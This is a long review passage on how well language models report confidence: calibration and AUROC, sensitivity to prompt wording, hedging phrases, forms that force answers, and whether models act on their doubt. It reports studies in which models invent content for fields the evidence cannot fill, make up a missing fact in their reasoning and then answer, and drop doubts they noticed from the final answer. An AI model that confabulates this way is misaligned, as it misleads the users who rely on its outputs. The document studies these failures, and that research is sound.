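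*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a writer by age, a judgment task on which stated confidence barely predicted correct answers. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Stated confidence depended mostly on which model was answering. It averaged 88% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so flagging answers below 75% would catch most of GPT-5.6 Sol's and very few of Gemini's, whether or not they were right.

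The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed those that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of them, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% every time.

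The model's confidence ratings were more reliable for ranking the conjectures than as probabilities of success. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to try the highest-rated conjectures first. The AUROC was 0.714, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and some of them share a method of proof.

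*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success before attempting tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Forecasting is a different task from judging a finished answer. Every model was overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

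OpenAI's later GPT-6 models are also overconfident in classification. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave models 9,852 yes-or-no decisions about whether a text contained a certain kind of error. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were more overconfident than the other models tested, all "decision models" that return a probability for each label instead of writing text. The decision models' confidence separated their right and wrong answers only moderately, but passing the strongest one's least confident cases to other decision models raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of error. Those gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose how many cases to pass on using the same data they used to measure the gains.

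### How the mix of questions changes AUROC

A high AUROC can come from the choice of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 easy questions, of which a model gets 98% right, and 1,000 hard ones, of which it gets 25% right. The model states 95% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one. Its AUROC is high over the whole test but 0.5 within each kind of question, because its confidence never changes within a kind.

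Over the whole test, the model has 1,230 right answers (980 easy and 250 hard) and 770 wrong ones (20 easy and 750 hard). Now draw one right and one wrong answer at random. In 77.6% of draws, the right answer is easy and the wrong one hard, so the right one has higher confidence. In 21.9%, both are of the same kind and tie. In the remaining 0.5%, the order is reversed. Counting ties as half:

AUROC = 0.776 + 0.219 ÷ 2 = 0.89

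The model's score rises from 0.50 to 0.89 even though its confidence still can't separate right answers from wrong ones among documents of the same difficulty. That confidence would be useless to a company whose documents are all hard. A company with both easy and hard documents could get the same result by flagging every hard one, if it had another way to recognize them.

ConfidenceBench has this kind of mix, with mathematics that is easy for most models and questions that no model could answer except by guessing. It reports Brier scores instead of AUROC, but the mix improves those too. Someone with the human tester's accuracy in each category would score 0.224 by stating the overall average of 66% on every question, and 0.157 by stating the average for each question's category. The second score is better than calibrated guessing and better than several of the models, yet it requires no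 insight into any single answer.

A narrow range of difficulty lowers AUROC. Khaitan and colleagues used only conjectures that the model rated at 50% or more, which excluded the hopeless ones it might easily have ranked last. An AUROC of 0.714 on this set may therefore reflect more skill than a higher figure on a quiz of mixed difficulty.

### From quiz questions to extraction, classification and code

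A company can correct for the mix of document types or fields by measuring AUROC separately for each one. Other differences between a quiz and a product, besides the wording of the request, are harder to correct for.

In extraction, many errors are misreadings rather than gaps in knowledge. A model may recognize that it doesn't remember the text of an obscure book, but notice nothing unusual when it reads a smudged 3 as an 8. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how strongly the model favored one answer over the others, which fits other evidence that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer. This gives some reason to expect high stated confidence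 from a model that misreads the same digit every time.

Unlike a quiz question, which has one answer, an invoice has several fields. If each of ten fields has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82%. A confidence score that works well for single fields can't simply be applied to the whole invoice.

In classification, whether an answer is correct depends on where people draw the line between labels. When GPT-6 Sol judged whether responses conflicted with their source material, it missed only 5.9% of the faulty ones but wrongly objected to 28.8% of the sound ones, possibly because it applied a stricter standard than the people who labeled the data. A model with a stricter standard can understand a text, be sure of its verdict and still be wrong by the labelers' definition.

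A coding answer is correct if the program works, which is often judged by tests the model hasn't seen. The point at which the model is asked for its confidence matters more for code than for quiz questions. If it is asked before starting, as in *Blind Spots*, it has to predict a long series of steps. If it is asked afterward, it may be able to use error messages and test results, so an inaccurate forecast at the start doesn't show that its confidence in the finished program would be equally inaccurate.

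## How the report changes with the wording and format of the request

A model's stated confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 100 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first gave a short answer and a confidence score together. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

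The researchers then kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in three ways. They asked for the probability that the answer was true, the same probability on a scale from 0 to 100, and the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. All three should give the same number. Compared with the first request, the other two changed scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Rewording had no consistent benefit. The 0-to-100 request raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both rewordings lowered Claude's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

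The sample is very small. The researchers dropped a disputed question, which left 99. DeepSeek got nine of these wrong and Claude got eight. If one of DeepSeek's errors moved from the lowest confidence to the highest, its AUROC would fall by 0.11. The 4% to 9% of decisions that changed are only four to nine answers. Some of Claude's changes may also be random, because the researchers couldn't turn off the randomness in its output and didn't repeat an identical request for comparison.

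A larger study, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), found less sensitivity to wording. It tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave similar scores when the prompt changed but the answer kept its meaning. However, most also gave similar scores to answers with different meanings, and a score can be steady because it doesn't depend on the answer. In the study's simulation, a score based only on the difficulty of the question reached an AUROC of 0.83.

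Rewording can also make a report unreadable. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave small open models five versions of each task and asked for confidence in a follow-up request. After one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of items in a sentiment test and 0.6% in a news-topic test. With three other versions, it usually did so for more than 80% of items. Software that treats a missing score as "no flag" would flag almost nothing after that paraphrase. Wording can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. Gemma 3 ignored one prompt that stated a threshold but followed paraphrases of it.

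Overconfidence was harder to remove by rewording the request. On a set of difficult exam questions, the five main models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. All five were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

### Scores that bunch near a threshold

The number of flags that change depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Suppose a company flags invoices for review when the model's confidence is below 90%, and a new prompt lowers every score by two points. If the scores for 10,000 invoices are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the new prompt adds about 400 flags. If 3,500 of the invoices score exactly 90%, the new prompt adds at least 3,500 flags. Changing the rule from "below 90%" to "90% or below" would also flag those 3,500 invoices, even if the scores stayed the same.

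Models' confidence scores bunch at a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam, mathematics and misconception questions. Llama 4 Maverick gave a score of 90 for 36% of its answers, GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68%. Depending on the model, the three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of all the scores it gave.

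Dai and Wang also found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100. They measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty, with 1 meaning that no available information is lost. The 0–20 scale raised this measure by 0.03 to 0.08 in all seven models they tested. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered it, because the models' scores still clustered near the top.

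These gains need confirmation, because some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it stated a confidence of 100, its most common score, and 78% of the time overall, so that score was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which would require its scores to separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

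### Token confidence depends on the prompt too

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that token confidence, which a developer might use instead of asking the model for a number, is also sensitive to the prompt. They tested five open models on each of four question sets. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing the answer's token probability.

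With just the question as context, average token confidence was 0.149. With the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability, it was 0.732. The order of the answers changed as well:

| Average over 20 combinations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, question only | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence therefore looks better in one comparison and worse in the other, although the answers are the same. With the question alone, the gap between the two kinds of confidence averaged 0.145 in AUROC, and changing the context moved it by 0.189. In calibration error, the gap was 0.304, and changing the context moved it by 0.287. These shifts may help explain why studies disagree about which kind of confidence is better.

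Most of the shift came from the instruction to answer briefly. When Kim and Kang added only that instruction, stated confidence lost its advantage in AUROC. One likely reason is that a chat model often answers a plain question with a full sentence, so a bare name has a low probability even when the model favors it. Whatever the reason, a threshold chosen under one prompt can't be reused under another.

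Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. On trivia questions, the models' confidence in a correct answer was 11 points higher when it had the dataset's standard spelling than when it had another accepted spelling. Across all the question sets, correct answers scored only 6 points higher than plausible wrong answers from another model, and the two scored the same in 46% of pairs. This matters for products in which one model checks another's answers.

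A model's reported confidence also depends on whether the prompt attributes the answers to the model or to the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the scores should have added up to 100%. When the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When it presented them as the user's answers, the total was between 135% and 243%.

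### Whether "likely" keeps one meaning

Hedges raise the same problem in another form, because software has to convert each phrase into a level of confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* fitted a value to each phrase from the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers to science questions and compared it with the value people give the phrase:

| | Fitted to GPT-4o | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
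| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

By these values, an answer with "I think" is more trustworthy than one with "very likely". The exact numbers are unreliable, though. The method gave "likely" a value of zero and several other phrases identical values, which suggests that it had few examples of some phrases. But human readings of these phrases can clearly mislead. On school mathematics, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, when scored with human readings, and about 0.6 when scored with fitted values.

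Unusual meanings for uncertainty phrases would do little harm if they stayed the same from task to task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether they do, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They defined a phrase's value as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) instead defines a phrase's value by accuracy. The two measures differ when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, because its internal confidence is then high and its accuracy low.

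Liu and Cohan used seven metrics. Variation here means the standard deviation divided by the average:

| Metric | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Error when a phrase's value predicts internal confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error on a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one phrase's value between datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between phrases within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
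| Correlation between the rankings of phrases on two datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of phrase values with accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation of phrase values with how well hedges, as people read them, match internal confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

For 12 of the 13 models, the same phrase varied more between datasets than different phrases varied within one dataset. "Likely" can therefore differ more between two tasks than "likely" and "perhaps" differ within one task.

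The rankings look more consistent, but partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a separate phrase. Without that category, the ranking correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, the presence of a hedge is a steadier signal than the choice of phrase, so software may do better to treat any hedge as a yes-or-no flag than to assign each phrase a different number.

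### Matching words to internal confidence

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured whether a model sounds as sure as it is. For each claim in a response, another model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this with internal confidence, which they estimated from 20 more responses:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

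The final score weights each level of internal confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 and often expressed no doubt. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Asking for doubt mattered more than the wording of the request, since the instructions had similar effects overall and none was best for every model.

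The paper's method, MetaFaith, uses one model to write instructions for another to reflect on its confidence and express it. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its responses 83% of the time. But faithful wording doesn't guarantee useful flags, because a model can be internally confident in a wrong answer. In most cases, faithfulness correlated only weakly to moderately with calibration error. When Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models, the differences in internal confidence between phrases shrank in all four.

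Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with numbers directly. They trained a small model on human ratings to turn hedged sentences into scores. The results for GPT-5-mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, were:

| | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Hedges after an instruction to hedge | 0.67 | 0.23 |
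| Stated number | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The number separated right answers from wrong ones much better, even though it had the highest calibration error, so it is more useful for choosing which answers to review.

### Required fields and null values

A form can leave a model no way to express doubt. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social-media posts that showed how many likes and replies they had received but not what the replies said. The models then had to describe people's reactions. They did this in prose, in a JSON form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value (null), and in a JSON form that required an answer in every field. Any specific description of the reactions was an invention:

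| Share of responses with invented content | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku's figure in the last column is 0% because it refused to fill in the form. Software would normally treat such a refusal as a failed request. Opus also refused in 39 of 53 attempts.

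The most informative comparison is between the form that allowed "insufficient evidence" and the one that didn't. Prose and JSON differed in more than format, because the forms asked for themes and a representative reaction, which a short prose answer could leave out. Allowing "insufficient evidence" eliminated GPT-5.5's inventions but made little or no difference for most of the open models. Usman also tested five of the open models, with 40 attempts each, using software that blocks any output that doesn't fit the form. None answered "insufficient evidence" for the sentiment, the themes or the reaction, although two did so 12 times in total for the level of controversy, a less important field.

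The type of field also mattered. In another test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's call that nobody had transcribed. When it had to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, it invented one in all 20 cases, but in the free-text field for a quote, it always wrote that no quote was available. Prompting doesn't reliably fix this. With required fields, an instruction not to infer sentiment had no effect on four of six models, though Usman ran only ten attempts per model.

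PhantomFill tests only cases with no evidence. On an invoice, a null value lets the model answer honestly when a date is missing, but it doesn't help when the model misreads a date without noticing. The results also don't show whether a model would use null for a date it could partly read. Researchers have measured little about optional fields, which a model can leave out.

Leaving a field out is different from returning null. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, records the two separately. Leaving out the date field when the document contains a date is an omission error, and filling it in when the document has no date is a hallucination. Software that turns null and missing fields into a blank loses the difference between a deliberate "not found" and a skipped field.

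### A report before or after the answer

A model writes a form from top to bottom, so the position of a confidence field determines what the score can depend on. *CALIBER* (2026) defines two different probabilities:

before = P(right | question)

after = P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

A confidence score given before the answer can reflect how hard the question is, but not a mistake the model goes on to make. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores given before and after the answer on 1,800 questions in each subject area. In nearly every case, the scores given afterward were better calibrated and predicted correctness better. Most of the gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics, where working through a problem reveals more about whether the answer is right.

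These results favor putting a flag after the answer, but they are about confidence scores, and there is little direct evidence on how the position of a yes-or-no flag in a form affects the report. The order may matter less for a reasoning model, which can work out its answer before it fills in the fields.

Asking for a model's confidence in a separate request, after it has answered, can worsen calibration. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek's calibration error was 0.029 when it gave its confidence with the answer and 0.133 when it was asked in a second request. Claude's error rose from 0.048 to 0.075, although its AUROC improved slightly. Tian and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 was less well calibrated when asked in a second request.

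Adding a field to the response form can change the model's answer as well as its report of uncertainty. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested classification with the category definitions in the form's field descriptions instead of the main prompt. Adding a required field before the label substantially improved performance for every model that had room to improve. The study did not test an unsure flag in that position, but a developer who adds one there should measure accuracy again.

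### "Unsure" as a label

Some classification prompts include a label for uncertainty. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) asked models to label sentences 1 if they were ableist toward autistic people, 0 if they were not, and −1 if the model was uncertain or the sentence was irrelevant. The models seemed to use 0 and −1 interchangeably, and DeepSeek sometimes returned labels that were not among the options, such as 0.5 for "undecided". When the researchers removed the −1 option, each model's labels became more consistent across repeated runs.

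The models may not have been more accurate without the option, since forcing a choice can hide doubt. The result is also hard to interpret because −1 had two meanings. A sentence that has nothing to do with autism is both irrelevant and not ableist, so a model could reasonably choose either label.

*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a related problem with a "refuse classification" option. When a model returns only the text of its chosen label, it is hard to tell which cases belong in the refusal group. A separate doubt field would let a model give its best label and also mark it as doubtful, but neither study compares that design with an "unsure" label.

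## Whether models act on the doubt they report

A model could state its confidence accurately and then ignore it when deciding whether to look something up, ask a question or go ahead.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* by measuring a model's confidence in one conversation and giving it a choice in another. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. Depending on the test, they measured confidence by asking the model for a probability, by comparing the token probabilities of "true" and "false", or by sampling 100 answers and counting how many agreed with the original one.

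### Bets, searches and challenges

In the betting test, the models estimated the chances of 366 future events, such as an AI company reaching $100 billion in revenue in 2027. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and opened after the models' training data ended. In a new conversation, each model got $100, saw the market's probability and had to bet according to its own estimate. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%, and against it if the market's probability is 75%.

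The right stake depends on the goal. To maximize expected winnings, the model should bet the whole $100. In another version the goal was logarithmic, which makes large losses count for more. The right share of the money to bet is then:

(p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

Here p is the model's probability for the side it backs and m is the market's. With 60% against 45%, the stake is $27.

The side of the bet matched the model's estimate at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in more than half of cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right stake than a bet of zero would have been.

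Most of the models could do the task itself. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market gave heads a 25% or 75% chance, six of the seven always picked the right side. Gemma, one of the small open models, picked the wrong side in two of four versions. An example in the coin-toss prompt for the logarithmic goal wrongly recommended a $13.30 bet where the formula gives $40, but this error affects the size of a bet, not the side.

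The search test used 400 trivia questions. The prompt offered a search tool that would return reliably correct answers, with the instruction "Use this tool only if you are unsure of your answer." Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and there was almost no relationship for Mistral's stated confidence or Llama's token confidence.

In the challenge test, the researchers told the model that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether it changed its answer. A consistent model should give way more often on answers it was less sure of. The table shows how closely each model did this, averaged over sets of questions on code, facts, science and mathematics. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

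| | Token confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Llama's behavior appears either unrelated to its confidence or fairly consistent with it, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The behavior was the same in both comparisons.

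### What the consistency score measures

The scores in the search and challenge tests are rank correlations. Pal and colleagues sorted a model's answers by confidence and split them into ten groups of equal size. For each group, they calculated how often the model answered without searching, or kept its answer when challenged. They then ranked the groups by confidence and by this rate. If no groups tie, the score is:

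1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ 990

where d is the difference between a group's two ranks. The score is 1 if the rate rises with every step up in confidence and −1 if it falls with every step. This allows each model its own threshold for "unsure", since only the order matters.

It also means the score ignores how much the behavior changes. A model scores 1 if it skips the search 90.0% of the time in its least confident group and slightly more often in each successive group, reaching 90.9% in the most confident. A model that always searches in the lower five groups and never in the upper five uses the tool far better, but scores about 0.87 because ties lower the score. Chance can also reorder groups with similar rates, since each group in the search test has only about 40 questions. If a model states the same confidence for many answers, there are fewer distinct groups to rank.

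Pal and colleagues then asked whether better-calibrated models act more consistently. Across eight combinations of test and confidence measure, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. They conclude that calibration on a fixed set of questions is a poor guide to how a model will act.

This conclusion is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish it. With seven, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the calibration correlations does. They range from −0.46 in one version of the betting test to 0.69 for searches with stated confidence. The average therefore obscures a fairly strong positive correlation in the search test, which is the one that most resembles an unsure channel.

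### Other explanations for the mismatch

The two conversations may elicit different beliefs. The betting test measured token confidence by making models answer "T" or "F" at once, but let them reason before placing a bet. They also saw the market's probability only when betting. A sensible bettor might move its estimate toward the market's, but that would usually shrink the bet without switching its side. Random choices don't explain the mismatch either, because the models mostly chose the same side under both goals. They may have had a fairly stable view that the confidence measurements missed.

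A model may use the search tool for reasons other than doubt. Searching carries no penalty and always returns the right answer, so a model could maximize its accuracy by searching every time. A model might also search because a topic looks obscure, or avoid searching because its training rewarded direct answers.

Pal and colleagues accept that their methods may not capture the belief a model acts on. They also suggest that a model may have no fixed confidence behind its decisions, and they think both explanations probably contribute. When they had the three open models state their confidence at the end of the first answer, consistency in the challenge test rose by 0.19 as measured by agreement among samples, but by only 0.01 as measured by token confidence.

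*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of separate conversations by having ten somewhat newer models state their confidence and choose whether to answer or abstain in the same response. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer between 0.1 and 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice for most questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding had a negligible effect.

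The researchers then ignored the models' choices and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, scaled so that different penalties are comparable:

| | Model decides | Threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 |
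| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.80 | −0.12 |

The models' stated confidence was useful, but they didn't act on it. However, abstaining on every question would have scored 0, so the threshold helped mostly by preventing answers on this very hard exam. Models' reluctance to abstain also depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, and that four larger models abstained more as the stated penalty rose.

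### Delegating to a teammate

Other experiments find that models can base decisions on their own confidence. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, introduced a test called the Delegate Game. The model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible between them. It never has to state its confidence. The researchers already know which questions the model gets right alone, so they can check whether it answers those and gives the others to the teammate.

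*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* found that six of nine models were more accurate on the GPQA graduate science questions they kept rather than delegated than on the full set, typically by 25 percentage points. The models were also more likely to delegate a question if their token probabilities had been spread over several options in the earlier test. There was little or no benefit on SimpleQA's short factual questions.

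A follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, replicated this with 11 models. Eight gained accuracy on GPQA's science questions and two on SimpleQA's factual questions. Question format accounted for much of the difference. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when these became multiple choice, and fewer models succeeded on the science questions when these became short-answer. Some failures came from a badly placed threshold for delegating, with Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegating too much and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little.

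To separate the threshold from the underlying signal, the follow-up calculated the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had earlier answered that question correctly. The highest value was 0.32. Suppose a model can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions, and it keeps 50 and delegates the rest. With a correlation of 0.32, it would keep 33 questions it gets right and 17 it gets wrong. Choosing at random, it would keep about 25 of each, so the ability is real, but delegation used as a flag would miss a third of the errors.

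Even this ability may come partly from clues in the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to delegate questions whose answer was a person, although it did about as well on those as on others. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) extended the game to models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and adjusted for such clues. After the adjustment, the correlation between the decision to answer or delegate and whether the model had earlier answered the question correctly was at most about 0.3. The decision's correlation with the spread of token probabilities reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but most OpenAI models were biased toward answering.

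A model can also use a confidence signal without using it well enough to help. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a better team result than the better of two fixed strategies, always answering and always delegating. It gained 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

These results are more consistent with Pal and colleagues' findings than they first appear. Both show that decisions follow confidence to some extent, with large differences between models and tasks. The correlations aren't comparable, because averaging answers into ten groups removes much of the noise that lowers a correlation based on single decisions. Ackerman also found that when models chose to answer in the game, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. If answers change that often between conversations, confidence measured in one conversation may not apply in the next.

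### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

Sometimes the doubt is about what the question means. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version, so a model could reasonably ask which version the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which people had labeled ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time.

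The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will label many ambiguous ones correctly even if it can't tell them from clear ones. The researchers also asked the models for an answer in the second case, so models that replied directly were partly following instructions.

Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often, although the questions were just as ambiguous. This could affect products that put search results or documents in the prompt, since the extra text may make a question look answerable without making clear what the user meant.

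The ten models were old by the time the study appeared, and the newest was from the GPT-4.1 family. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that newer models have the same problem. In its task, models had to place pieces by following instructions, some of them ambiguous. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification too rarely to show whether they asked at the right times. When models did ask, they almost always named the unclear piece.

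### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

A reasoning model sometimes expresses doubt and then answers anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. The test counts a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

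Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. When allowed to reason at greater length, one of these models became more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

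This comparison covers two open models from early 2025. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), a newer study of small Qwen3 models, found the same pattern. In one example, a 36-minute payphone call costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the price of the earlier minutes is missing. The models often noticed the missing price, made one up and calculated a total. When Qwen3-4B identified a missing fact in its reasoning, it still gave an answer more than 40% of the time.

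Li and Gu tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 744 questions, partly from AbstentionBench. The models abstained on about half of the unanswerable ones. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised this to between 70% and 79%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most about two points. The models could therefore already detect many of the unanswerable questions, and the instruction changed how they responded to them.

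The newest models vary widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

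Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version, where the right option is listed, as an error. That is too strict for a product, where a model should abstain whenever it doesn't know the answer. A model that doesn't know the answer also can't tell when the right option has been removed, so the small increase in abstentions may reflect limited knowledge of Arctic science as much as a failure to act on doubt. Still, the result shows that a high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model notices when no option is correct.

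### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A model asked for the date on an invoice needs one kind of doubt if the date is smudged, because its answer may be wrong, and another if there is no date, because it shouldn't give one at all. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one confidence score can cover both problems, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

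The models answered questions from SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but was much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. Signals inside the models reached 0.97 to 0.99 on that second task, but much of this came from differences in wording, since a program that used only the words in the question scored 0.87.

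Wagner therefore repeated the test on questions from Reddit, about half of which rested on a false assumption. Token confidence performed at or near chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67, and the internal signals gave 0.69 to 0.78. A model can fluently and confidently answer a question that rests on a false assumption, so raising the confidence threshold would not reliably catch such questions.

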